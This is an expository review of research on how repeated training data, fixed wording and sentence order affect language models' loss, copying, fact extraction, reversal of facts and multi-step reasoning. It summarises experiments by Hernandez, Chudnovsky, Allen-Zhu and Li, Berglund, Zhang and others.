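Repeating part of the training data does little harm at low repeat counts. When Chai and Xiong replaced half of a training budget with a subset seen twice, the loss rose by at most 0.004 bits per byte. No mixture with repeats measurably beat fresh text, and the loss increased with the repeat count. The increase was still only about a quarter of what their formula for full repetition would predict. These estimates cover repeat counts up to 32.

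At higher repeat counts, the damage can be out of proportion to the amount of repeated text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained every model on 100 billion tokens, of which typically 90% were unique and 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. They varied the subset's size and repeat count together to keep the repeated share constant. They measured the damage by each model's effective size, which is the size at which a model trained only on unique text would have the same loss.

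A model with 800 million parameters did worst when it trained 100 times on a subset of about 100 million tokens, 0.1% of the training budget. Its loss was nearly as high as that of a model with 340 million parameters trained without repeated data. Leaving out the repeated data, which made up 10% of the run, would have harmed the model much less.

Hernandez and colleagues explain this with rough numbers. A clean 800-million model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a clean 400-million model about 2.2. Suppose that the larger model can bring its loss on the repeated tenth of its training data down to zero by memorizing it, but only by using so much of its capacity that it predicts everything else like the smaller model. Its average training loss would be

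$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98,$$

which is slightly below 2.0. Training pushes down the average loss on whatever tokens the model is given, so it favors the exchange, even though the model becomes worse at predicting new text.

The same reasoning suggests why the damage peaks at an intermediate number of repeats. The model can't memorize a large subset repeated only a few times, because it has neither enough capacity nor enough exposures. When a tiny subset is repeated thousands of times, the model memorizes it easily, with little harm to anything else. The harm is greatest when memorization is possible but uses a large part of the model. Consistent with this, the worst results came when the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

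This is a form of double descent, a pattern in which test loss falls, rises and then falls again as a model or its training grows. Hernandez and colleagues saw the complete pattern within single training runs when 90% of the training tokens were repeats. With 50% repeats, the loss barely improved for a long stretch instead of rising.

The damage persisted after pretraining. A model trained on 90% repeated text, at the most harmful number of repeats, was then fine-tuned on unique computer code. It forgot the repeated text fairly quickly but still did worse than a model trained on the code from scratch.

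### Copying from the prompt

Repeated training data hurt models' ability to copy from the prompt more than it hurt their predictions on ordinary text. Hernandez and colleagues pasted the opening paragraph of the first *Harry Potter* novel 11 times in a row and measured how well each model predicted the result. A model that can copy from its prompt should predict the later copies easily. With only 3% of the training tokens repeated, at the worst repeat count, the models' effective size fell by a factor of up to 3 on this test, compared with at most 1.15 on ordinary text. The worst-affected models predicted the paragraph no better after seeing more copies of it in the prompt.

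The likely mechanism involves induction heads. An attention head is a part of a language model that uses information from earlier tokens to help predict the next one. An induction head works with another head in an earlier layer to find a previous occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. If "Dursley" has already appeared in a passage and the current token is "Durs", an induction head makes "ley" more likely. This works for any name, even one that wasn't in the training data.

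Hernandez and colleagues fed the models repeated sequences of random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. They call this the prefix-matching score. With 3% repeats, the models' effective size, as judged by this score, fell by an average factor of 1.47 according to a chart caption, which matches the 32% average fall in the paper's summary. The main text gives a factor of 2, but the average is the safer figure. The score worsened more than the overall loss only when a small share of the data was repeated, whereas copying worsened disproportionately at every share.

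When the name "Dursley" reappeared inside the invented word "unDursleyish", a two-layer model trained on unique text gave the correct token "ley" a probability of 68%, while one trained on repeated data gave it 0.4%. Hernandez and colleagues could not determine whether the induction head had become weaker or other heads were interfering with it. Their results show that copying and induction heads deteriorate together, which is good but not conclusive evidence that one causes the other.

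### The most harmful repeat count

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter ranged from roughly 100 for the largest models to tens of thousands for some of the small ones. They extrapolated that even a second exposure could noticeably harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but noted that a longer training run would reduce the damage. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, training larger models on more tokens. They kept the repeated share of the data at 10% and varied the repeat count from one to as many as 20,000.

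The damage again peaked at an intermediate number of repetitions. The largest model, with the standard budget of 20 tokens per parameter, trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, of which about 690 million were repeats. Its loss was worst when those repeats came from a pool of about 4.5 million tokens, each seen about 155 times. For the 34-million-parameter model, the worst pool had only about 50,000 tokens, each seen about 1,400 times. Larger models were therefore harmed most by larger pools repeated fewer times, which fits the idea that repetition does harm only when the pool is large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

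Across all the model sizes and budgets, the highest loss was only 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a clean run. Chudnovsky and colleagues argue that these percentages understate the waste, and they convert them into compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. They fitted a curve to the losses of six clean runs:

$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 \times 10^{5}\, C^{-0.317}.$$

For any run damaged by repeated data, the curve shows how much compute a clean run would need to reach the same loss. The share of compute wasted is called the compute-equivalent loss. At its worst repeat count, the 344-million-parameter model matched a clean run that used 67% as much compute, so repeating a tenth of its data wasted a third of its compute. For the smallest model, the share wasted was 19%.

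The curve is so flat that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, which makes the estimate sensitive. By this formula, a clean run at the 344-million model's full budget would have a loss of about 2.93, and cutting its compute by a third would raise the loss by less than 0.1. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the one-third estimate barely changed when they left out any one of the six clean runs, but they treat the percentages as approximate and the peak itself as the firm result.

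The formula for the most harmful repeat count, $R^{\text{peak}} = 2.31 \times 10^{10}\,N^{-0.96}$, cannot hold for very large models, because at about 60 billion parameters it gives a single exposure, which is no repetition. We therefore can't use it to decide whether, for example, seven passes over Wikipedia are safe for a model with 30 billion parameters.

### The same peak in linear regression

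Chudnovsky and colleagues also reproduced the pattern without a language model, using linear regression. The learner predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum of inputs and estimates the weights from examples. In their setup, $y$ depends on $p$ inputs, but the learner observes only $m$ of them. The contribution of the hidden inputs looks like random error, and the learner may fit accidental patterns in it as if they were real.

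With separate examples, these errors are independent and partly cancel. With $r$ copies of one example, the same hidden inputs produce the same error every time, so nothing cancels. Let the matrices $C_u$ and $C_d$ summarize the observed inputs of the unique and the duplicated examples. The weight that the learner gives to the data is $C_u + rC_d$, but the errors enter as $C_u + r^2C_d$. The expected error on new examples is proportional to

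$$1 + \operatorname{tr}\left[(C_u + rC_d)^{-1}(C_u + r^2C_d)(C_u + rC_d)^{-1}\right],$$

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

When $r$ is small, the duplicated examples have too little influence to matter. When a handful of examples has a very large $r$, the learner fits them exactly, but they constrain only a few combinations of its $m$ weights, and the unique data determine the rest. In between, the duplicated pool has enough influence to distort the weights and enough examples to distort many of them. Simulations agreed with the formula. The most harmful pool was larger when the learner had more observed inputs, the counterpart of a larger model.

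This makes it unlikely that the peak is specific to one model design or training method. The regression and a language model may still fail for different reasons, and the regression has nothing that corresponds to an induction head.

### Removing duplicates

Evidence from language tasks is mixed on whether removing duplicates helps, as it should if exact copies do harm. Muennighoff and colleagues removed every sample that shared a 100-character passage with another, then repeated the remaining 21 billion tokens four times. This did not improve scores on their 19 tasks, but selecting the text that another model predicted best did. Filtering helped more on a second, noisier dataset. Earlier research had found that removing duplicates lowers the loss on new text, but according to Muennighoff and colleagues it had not tested language tasks.

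The later work on repeat counts offers a possible explanation. Two or three copies of a page do a model almost no harm, and most duplicates in a reasonably clean corpus may be repeated only that often. A legal notice or page template that appears hundreds of times is closer to the harmful range. Repeat counts for individual documents would distinguish the two cases, but developers usually report the share of a corpus that consists of duplicates, which does not.

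### Held-out loss and stored facts

Nearly all of these results are for held-out loss. Like the average loss on a whole biography, held-out loss mostly reflects stock phrasing, and new text contains few of the facts the model saw in training. Extra passes could therefore improve held-out loss without helping the model answer where Anya Briar Forger was born, or teach it her birthplace while held-out loss got worse.

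The copying test is no better a test of stored knowledge. Its prompt contains the answer, and a damaged induction head affects the model's ability to find it there. To answer a question about Anya, the model has to recall a city that isn't in the prompt.

The few task scores have similar limits. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The model that had seen its pretraining data 256 times answered 79.9% of the questions exactly, compared with 82.4% for the model trained on fresh text. SQuAD supplies a passage containing each answer, so the lower score reflects weaker reading and not necessarily lost facts.

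## Why can a model recite a fact and still fail a question about it?

A model can store a fact as the continuation of a particular text without connecting that fact to the person it describes. If a biography always appears in the same words and order, the model can predict the later sentences from the earlier ones, but a question usually gives only the name. In the best-known experiment on this problem, a model that made about 540 passes over one biography per person could supply nearly every detail in its original place in the text but answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. With five varied biographies per person and the same amount of training, it answered almost 97% correctly. Even then, it could not name a person when given the details.

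### Questions about the other half

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on only the biographies of their 100,000 invented people. In the basic setup, each person had one biography, and every biography gave the birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work in that order. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in its original training data.

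The main model had 124 million parameters and made about 540 passes over its training data. Given the text before a detail, it predicted the detail's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning on half of the people, it could answer nearly all the questions about them, but its average accuracy on questions about the other half was 9.7%.

Larger models with more training failed too. One with 302 million parameters made about 1,000 passes over biographies that Llama, a language model from Meta, had written in more natural prose, and its accuracy averaged 10.0%. Another had 682 million parameters, almost 7,000 for each person, and could not answer the questions after about 1,350 passes. Fine-tuning can make a model forget what it learned earlier, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a method that changes the weights only slightly, but accuracy barely improved.

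The abstract of Allen-Zhu and Li's 2024 conference version gives the accuracy for unvaried text as 0%. That is nearly right for most of the attributes, but accuracy reached 33% for the birth date, which always came first, directly after the name. Guessing can also raise the average, because a model that always answers "New York, NY" gets 13.7% of the city-of-work questions right. If the model did no better than that on those questions, the remaining four attributes averaged about 3%.

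### Facts tied to the text before them

In Anya Briar Forger's biography, her employer, Meta Platforms, comes after her name, birth date, birth city, university and major. On every pass, the model predicts "Meta" from those same details, and any of them can serve as a cue. There are more than 13 million possible combinations of birth date and birth city, so those two details almost always identify one person among 100,000. Training rewards a correct prediction whichever cue produces it, so the model can learn, in effect, that the person who was born on October 2, 1996, and studied communications at MIT worked for Meta. That doesn't help it answer a question that mentions only Anya's name.

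Allen-Zhu and Li looked for this with position probing. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They gave the trained model a biography and recorded these numbers just before each of the six details. At each point, they trained probes to predict the details still to come. If the model connected Anya directly with Meta, a probe should be able to predict her employer from the numbers computed soon after her name.

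With one biography per person, the probes could reliably identify a detail only when the text was about to state it. They identified the first token of the birth city 5.9% of the time just before the birth date, and every time just before the city. Accuracy for the employer was still about 2% after the text had given the birth date, birth city and university, and rose to nearly 100% only at the words leading into the employer's name. When each person had five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probes could read all six details almost perfectly from the first position tested, before the text had stated any of them.

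A low probe score early in the text is not proof on its own, since a model doesn't need to work out the employer until just before naming it. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore ran a second test, giving the model only the person's full name. A probe's accuracy in reading the six details from the name closely matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy in answering questions. So fine-tuning taught the model the question format, but failed because the model could not retrieve the answers from the name.

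Another dataset showed that the order of the sentences creates these links. In its biographies, the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the city of work, while the order of the three pairs varied. Probes read the second detail of a pair much better once the first had appeared, even though the biographies varied in other ways.

### The same exposure with more variety

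Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies but kept the model and the length of training the same. The table gives the average accuracy on questions about people whose questions the model had not seen in training.

| Biographies for each person | Approximate passes over each version | Question accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 540 | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in a random order | 540 | 4.4% |
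| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 108 | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 108 | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 108 | 96.6% |

Every run lasted 80,000 steps, with 96 sequences of 512 tokens per step. A biography has about 73 tokens, so each run covered roughly 540 biographies per person, however many versions there were. With five versions per person, the model made about a fifth as many passes over each text as it did with one. The improvement therefore came from variety, since each fact appeared about as often in every run.

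Shuffling the sentences about each person helped more than rewording them, as we would expect if the model relies on earlier sentences as cues. Five rewordings in the same order always put the birth date before the birth city, so the model could still use the date as a cue for the city. Shuffling the sentences into five different orders made that cue unreliable but kept the name at the start of every version. Using a single random order for each person made results worse, because the model still saw only one fixed text per person and the birth date no longer came right after every name. Replacing the pronouns with the person's full name, which put the name close to every detail, also helped.

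These comparisons don't isolate the effect of extra passes, because no two runs differ only in the number of passes over the same text. The 682-million-parameter model made more passes than the 124-million-parameter one, but it was also larger. All of the runs also made far more than the two to five passes that builders commonly plan.

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) tracked the accuracy of tiny models as they trained on 100 artificial facts, each a pair of tokens placed in a sequence of filler tokens. The filler followed one of ten patterns, and each fact appeared in one to nine of them. Every model eventually recalled the facts perfectly in the patterns where it had seen them. In some setups, though, a model that had seen each fact in very few patterns never learned to produce it in new ones, however long training continued. Showing each fact in more patterns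 slowed learning at first but gave better results in the end. For short runs, a medium number of patterns worked best.

In a 2024 study of storage capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models for 1,000 passes over one fixed biography per person and others on about 1,000 freshly reworded and reordered biographies per person. Both groups reached about the same capacity, with the fixed-text models slightly behind. However, Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier experiments suggest that the fixed-text models could answer hardly any questions about the facts they had stored.

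### Help from questions and from other people

Mixed training, as Allen-Zhu and Li call it, can also make the facts in a person's biography available, without varying the biography. The model trains on all the biographies and on questions about half the people at the same time, rather than seeing the questions only afterwards. With a single biography per person, accuracy on questions about the other half rose to 86.6%, or 77.7% for the more natural biographies written by Llama. Questions made up 80% of the training tokens, so by the same arithmetic as before, the model made only about 108 passes over the biographies.

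The model learned in an odd order, starting with the answers to the training questions and then the biographies of the same people. It learned the other group's biographies later, and finally how to answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to students who study past exam papers and then look for the same material in the textbook. Accuracy was better when questions made up a larger share of the data, which limits the method's value for ordinary pretraining. The original Llama, for example, took about 2% of its training tokens from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

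Later work suggests why mixing helps. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Models trained on biographies and questions together did better on questions than models trained on one and then the other, by more than 38 percentage points, although both had learned the biographies. The researchers then compared a model's internal state when it reads a fact in a biography with its state when it reads a question about the same fact. For one attribute, the two states were similar enough for recall in 76% of cases after mixed training, but in only 20% after separate training. Mixed training had pushed the model to use the name and the type of detail as its cue, and both appear in a question.

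Describing one group of people in varied ways can also make facts about another group easier to extract. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original people, whom they call the minority, kept one biography each, with its sentences in one random order. Fine-tuning used only questions about celebrities, but accuracy on questions about the minority rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probing showed that the model tied the minority's details more closely to their names than before.

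If training used every biography equally often, only a sixth of the biographies the model saw were about the minority. In a run of the usual length, the model would then have seen each minority biography about 90 times instead of 540. The facts about the minority became far easier to extract even though the model saw them less often.

The extra text helped only when it resembled the biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li made Wikipedia articles and books half of the training data, the model learned better English but still couldn't answer the questions. The gain was also smaller when the minority's biographies kept the standard sentence order while the celebrities' were shuffled. Real models train on many differently worded accounts of famous people. They may learn from those to tie details to names, and then do the same for a person whom the corpus describes only once. The 9.7% score comes from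 a model that had never seen any fact stated in two ways, so it is a poor estimate of what a real model learns from a repeated page.

### Larger models and more natural text

The original experiments used biographies made from templates or short ones written by Llama, and no model had more than 682 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with a billion parameters and biographies of 20 million people. The larger scale does not address the objection that a model trained only on biographies has never learned to read ordinary text.

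Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Acquisition and Application of Novel Knowledge in Large Language Models*, started with two pretrained models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They invented 8,507 people by combining and altering the details of real ones, then had GPT-4 write a Wikipedia-style passage of about 410 tokens about each person. Each passage stated 16 facts on average, often several in one sentence. They trained the models on these passages until the models could predict them almost perfectly, then asked questions whose answers were in the text. The table gives the share of answers that matched exactly.

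| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 0% | 0% |
| Passages, then questions | 21.2% | 20.4% |
| Passages and questions mixed | 32.8% | 31.5% |
| With sentences shuffled | 37.3% | 42.2% |
| With sentences shuffled, and phrases shuffled within them | 72.0% | 53.9% |

The models received five example questions with answers in the prompt, so the question format does not explain the failure in the first row. The ranking matches the earlier experiments, in which models recited text but could not supply its facts when asked, and mixing in questions or shuffling sentences helped. But the gains were much smaller here. With sentence shuffling, these much larger models reached only about 40%, compared with 70% for the small models in the earlier experiments.

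The position of a fact explains part of the difference. Models learned facts from early sentences better than facts from late ones, and within a sentence they learned the first fact better than those after it. Shuffling whole sentences doesn't change the order inside them, so if a sentence gives a birth date and then a birthplace, the date still comes first each time and the model can keep using it as a cue. Shuffling phrases as well breaks this fixed order, and it produced the largest gains in the table, although the resulting sentences are hardly natural English.

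### Extracting a fact and reasoning with it

A model that can answer a direct question about a fact may still be unable to use that fact in many other ways. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li took models that had trained on five shuffled biographies per person and could state almost anyone's birth date or major. They fine-tuned these models to do something simple with the facts, again using one group of people for training and another for testing.

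In one task, the model had to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. A model that knows everyone's birth month only has to learn which of the 12 months are even. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, the model was right 75.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another task, each of the 100 majors had an arbitrary "luckiness" score, and the model had to say which of two people had the luckier major. With 50,000 people in the training set, it was right 53.9% of the time, barely above the 50.5% for guessing.

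The difficulty almost disappeared when the model wrote out the relevant facts before answering. Accuracy rose to 99.6% on questions about the luckier major. But training on written-out facts did little to improve the models' accuracy when they had to answer directly. The models also struggled to give a person's birth year on its own, even when they could recite the whole date, because in training the month and day had always come before the year.

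Allen-Zhu and Li saw the same weakness in GPT-4 in 2023. It could give the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1910, but when asked to compare those dates, it was right 52.3% of the time. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which removes much of this difficulty for comparisons. This helps less with reverse lookup, because the model would have to write down the name it cannot find.

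### The reversal curse

Allen-Zhu and Li tested reverse lookup, which means finding a person from their details. Accuracy stayed near zero even when the question gave all six details and asked only for a first name. Mixed training did not help, and neither did five shuffled biographies with the full name in every sentence. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some of the details before the name, which is the order the question uses, so the model no longer had to reverse anything.

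Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) independently found the same failure and named it in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." Thirty facts always put the name first, and another 30 put the description first. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. They then tested the models on new questions in both directions.

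| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The score of 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. When asked in reverse, the models gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one, so there was no sign of partial learning. The training data also included other facts in both orders, which could have taught the models that such statements can be reversed, but this did not help. Enlarging the dataset from about 3,000 to 40,000 examples made no difference either. In a related experiment, Llama models trained for 20 epochs on instructions that paired questions with answers scored above 80% when the order matched the training order and below 7% when it was reversed.

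Varying the wording of a fact has a different effect from varying the order of its parts. In this experiment, thirty paraphrases were enough for the models to answer new questions in the trained direction, but every paraphrase kept the name and the description in the same order. Shuffling Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies likewise rearranged the details after the name but never put them before it.

Models can fail to reverse facts they have to recall from their weights, though GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt. Real facts are harder to test because nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which the training data stated them. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. Llama models that had not been trained to avoid discussing private individuals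 showed the same gap, which suggests that GPT-4 was not simply declining to answer. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, GPT-4 could produce the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the preceding sentence 0.8% of the time. It could find the preceding verse of the Bible by writing down the verse number and subtracting one, because Bible texts on the web print the number before each verse.

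A model can recite "A is B" and still fail to name A when asked about B because it learns by predicting text from left to right. Training on "A is B" adjusts its weights to make B more probable after A, but doesn't train it to predict A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that when a simplified model trains on facts in one direction only, the weights that would store the reverse direction stay at zero. More passes over the same text would strengthen the forward direction and leave the reverse unchanged.

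If left-to-right prediction is the cause, models trained with other objectives should behave differently, and some do. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. But filling in blanks doesn't always help. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model to predict masked words from the text on both sides, and it got most ordinary, forward questions wrong. It could predict a hidden "Bellevue" from the "WA" next to it, so training did little to connect the city with a person's name.

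Even when such training lets a model answer reverse questions, the model may not have stored the fact in a single form that works in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two kinds of masked training on four reversal tests. Models answered reverse questions only if they had practiced predicting the name itself, and their internal states suggested that they stored the two directions separately. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that even the whole internet does not supply both directions for every fact, because most names and facts appear too rarely.

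## What surface patterns does a model learn in place of the fact?

A model can learn which words go together without learning the relation that a sentence states between them. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the next word, and models usually pick up the simplest one first. In an experiment with invented countries and cities, a model trained on ten plain statements of each fact answered every direct question, but only 39% of the questions that combined two facts. Studies of large pretrained models also find that accuracy rises with how often the words of a fact appear together, but they measure frequency, not the effect of repeating the same text.

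### How a shortcut takes hold

In the biographies of invented people, the surface cue for a detail was the text before it. A cue can be simpler, such as the presence of two particular words. Suppose a model trains on the invented fact "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." It could store the relation between the city and the country, or it could learn only the co-occurrence statistic that "Copperton" is likely once "Andoria" and "capital" have appeared. A sentence about how Copperton stopped being Andoria's capital would produce much the same statistic.

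Either kind of learning lowers the loss, and once one of them predicts the word well, training has little reason to add the other. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the correct token, and $z$ the raw score from which it computes that probability. The loss on that token changes with the score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p - 1.$$

When the model gives the correct token a probability $p$ of 0.5, training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 0.5. When $p$ is 0.99, the strength is 0.01, one-fiftieth as much. If a co-occurrence statistic brings the model to 99%, training barely pushes it to learn the relation itself.

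Neural networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, which researchers call shortcut learning. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argue that word co-occurrence is the shortcut that keeps fine-tuned models from using new facts. They tested this by giving models the same facts in two kinds of text, one that allows the shortcut and one that makes it much less useful.

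### Plain statements and indirect texts

The dataset has 20 invented countries, each with a capital city famous for one animal. Copperton, for instance, is famous for its lion. The plain version states each fact in ten differently worded sentences, such as "Copperton serves as the capital of Andoria."

The indirect version conveys each fact through a label that holds only within one passage. A passage might assign a different color to each of four cities, with green for Copperton, and end with the statement that the capital of Andoria is colored green. To predict "green," the model has to connect Andoria with Copperton and then find Copperton's color in the passage. All four cities appear equally often, so their presence alone doesn't reveal the answer. Two other indirect forms are quiz questions that list four cities and give the letter of the correct one.

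Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Google's Gemma on each version. The table shows the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, given five worked examples with each question.

| Test | Example | Plain statements | Indirect texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four animals to choose from | 58.2% | 98.8% |
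| Reverse question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step question | Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

A model can answer the direct question from word co-occurrence alone, because the question contains both "Copperton" and "famous." Co-occurrence doesn't help with the two-step question, since no plain statement mentions Andoria and the lion together. A larger model did no better when trained on plain statements. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 35.0% on two-step questions after that training, compared with 91.2% after training on indirect texts.

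The multiple-choice result for the indirect texts is nearly meaningless, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because training included quiz questions in the same form. The 65.0% on comparisons is weak, since guessing gets about half of them right. The 52.5% on reverse questions is far above the near-zero scores in the reversal-curse experiments, probably because some of the plain statements put the city before the country and others put it after.

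Indirect texts had a smaller advantage over plain statements when the facts were real. On a set of facts recently added to Wikipedia, the smaller Llama 3 answered 61.3% of multi-step questions after training on plain statements and 74.6% after training on indirect texts. Before fine-tuning, it already answered 81.3% of the single-step questions and 27.4% of the multi-step ones, so many of these facts were not new to it.

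### The negation test

Questions show whether a model can use a fact, but not what it learned instead. To find out, Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gives to true and false statements. For a country $h$, a relation $r$ such as "capital city," the correct city $t$ and a random other city $t'$, they computed

$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid r,h)}{p(t' \mid r,h)}, \qquad \text{negation ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid r,h)}{p(t \mid \neg r,h)}.$$

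The comparison ratio measures how much more likely the model is to complete "The capital city of Andoria is" with Copperton than with another city. The negation ratio compares the probability of Copperton after "is" with its probability after "is not."

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Andoria is" with Copperton 90% of the time and Northbridge 0.1% of the time, and still gives Copperton 88% when "is" becomes "is not." The comparison ratio is 900, which suggests the model has learned the fact well, but the negation ratio is only 1.02. The model has associated "Copperton" with the words "capital" and "Andoria," and adding "not" barely changes its prediction. A model that had learned the relation would give Copperton a much lower probability after "is not," because the sentence would then be false.

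Models trained on plain statements had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, despite the ten wordings. After training on indirect texts, both ratios were clearly above 1.

But a model can also fail on a negated sentence for other reasons. Kim, Koo and Lim point out in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that a wrong answer to a negated question may come from poor handling of negation or from not knowing the fact. The comparison between the two texts partly answers this objection, because the same pretrained models did respond to "not" after indirect training and so were not simply unable to process the word.

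In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models afterwards treated the claim as true. We would expect this if a model learns mainly from co-occurrence, because the warning changes what the document means but not how often the words of the claim appear together.

### Layers and active forgetting

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below. Zhang and colleagues used layer ablation to find which layers held what the model had learned during fine-tuning. They restored the weights of some layers to their values before fine-tuning and tested the model again, repeating this for a growing block of layers, once starting from the bottom of the stack and once from the top.

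After training on plain statements, accuracy on direct questions depended on the middle layers, while multiple-choice accuracy depended on the lowest third. After training on indirect texts, both depended on the lowest third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence statistics are stored mainly in the middle layers, and that the lower layers hold the form of knowledge that supports reasoning. Plain statements teach some of that form, since the model scored 58.2% on multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 25%. But the co-occurrence shortcut then brings the loss down to its floor, and this learning stops early.

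One remedy, called active forgetting, is to fine-tune the model on plain statements, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their original weights, and fine-tune it again on the same text. The reset raises the loss again, so the lower layers have something to learn from in the second round. With this method, the smaller Llama 3 model's accuracy on two-step questions about invented countries rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. Its accuracy rose from 61.3% to 66.2% on recent Wikipedia facts, and only from 30.9% to 33.0% on questions about a set of Wikipedia articles.

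Training only the lowest third of the layers from the beginning did not help, probably because those layers can also store co-occurrence statistics when they are the only ones being trained.

Active forgetting uses the same text again in its second round, but its gain probably didn't come from the additional passes alone. Zhang and colleagues tried 3 to 20 passes for each method and kept the number that gave the best multiple-choice score, so ordinary fine-tuning could already have used more passes if they had helped. Because they kept only the best number, the experiment doesn't measure what each extra pass adds.

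Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models for 30 epochs on biomedical and academic facts, almost all of them new to the models, and tracked their progress after each pass. Within a few epochs, the models could repeat nearly all of the facts. They learned to answer two-step questions much later or not at all, and final accuracy on these questions ranged from 4.6% to 18.2% across six models. Once a model had memorized a fact, the loss was too small to drive further change. Active forgetting tries to undo this same blocking effect.

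Dai and colleagues copied a fine-tuned model's internal state for a name from one layer into another, without giving the model any new information. With the best choice of layers, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the biomedical two-step questions rose from 18.2% to 45.8%. They found the best layers by checking which ones produced the right answer, so 45.8% is an upper limit. The gain still shows that many of the facts were in the model but in the wrong place for reasoning.

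*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives a different account of the failure. Shi trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for 40 epochs on one sentence and six paraphrases about each changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship. The models could then repeat the fact at least 97% of the time. But they were right only about 30% of the time when a question used the fact as an intermediate step, such as asking for the head of state of the person's country of citizenship. A common mistake was to answer with the new country instead of its head of state.

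Shi's explanation is that the later part of the computation starts to need the country in the early-to-middle layers, but fine-tuning leaves the new country near the output, as a word ready to be printed. In one model, Shi overwrote the state in the early-to-middle layers with the state the model normally has after reading the country's name, and accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 54%. Inserting the state for an unrelated name gave an accuracy of at most 20%.

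These studies agree that a fact has to be available early enough for later layers to build on it, but they differ on where fine-tuning usually puts it. Zhang and colleagues point to the middle layers and Shi to the layers near the output, though the location may vary between tasks and models. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, describe cases in which fine-tuning works, such as a model that is trained on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and correctly answers that people in his city speak Japanese. They also found that models can learn facts in both early and late layers, and that the location affects which kinds of questions the models can then answer.

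### Why ten wordings were not enough

The result for plain statements agrees with the biography experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li, in which five varied versions of each text were enough for almost perfect answers to direct questions. The model here also answered direct questions perfectly after training on plain statements, but it scored 38.8% on two-step questions even after seeing ten wordings. The models trained on varied biographies also struggled to compare facts.

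A plain statement about Andoria also gives fewer cues for predicting the capital than a biography gives for its facts. The main cues are the country's name and the word "capital", and a direct question contains both, so a model that has learned only that these words appear with the city's name can answer it. Pretrained Llama models failed on direct questions when their further training used only long passages about invented people, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the 100% result.

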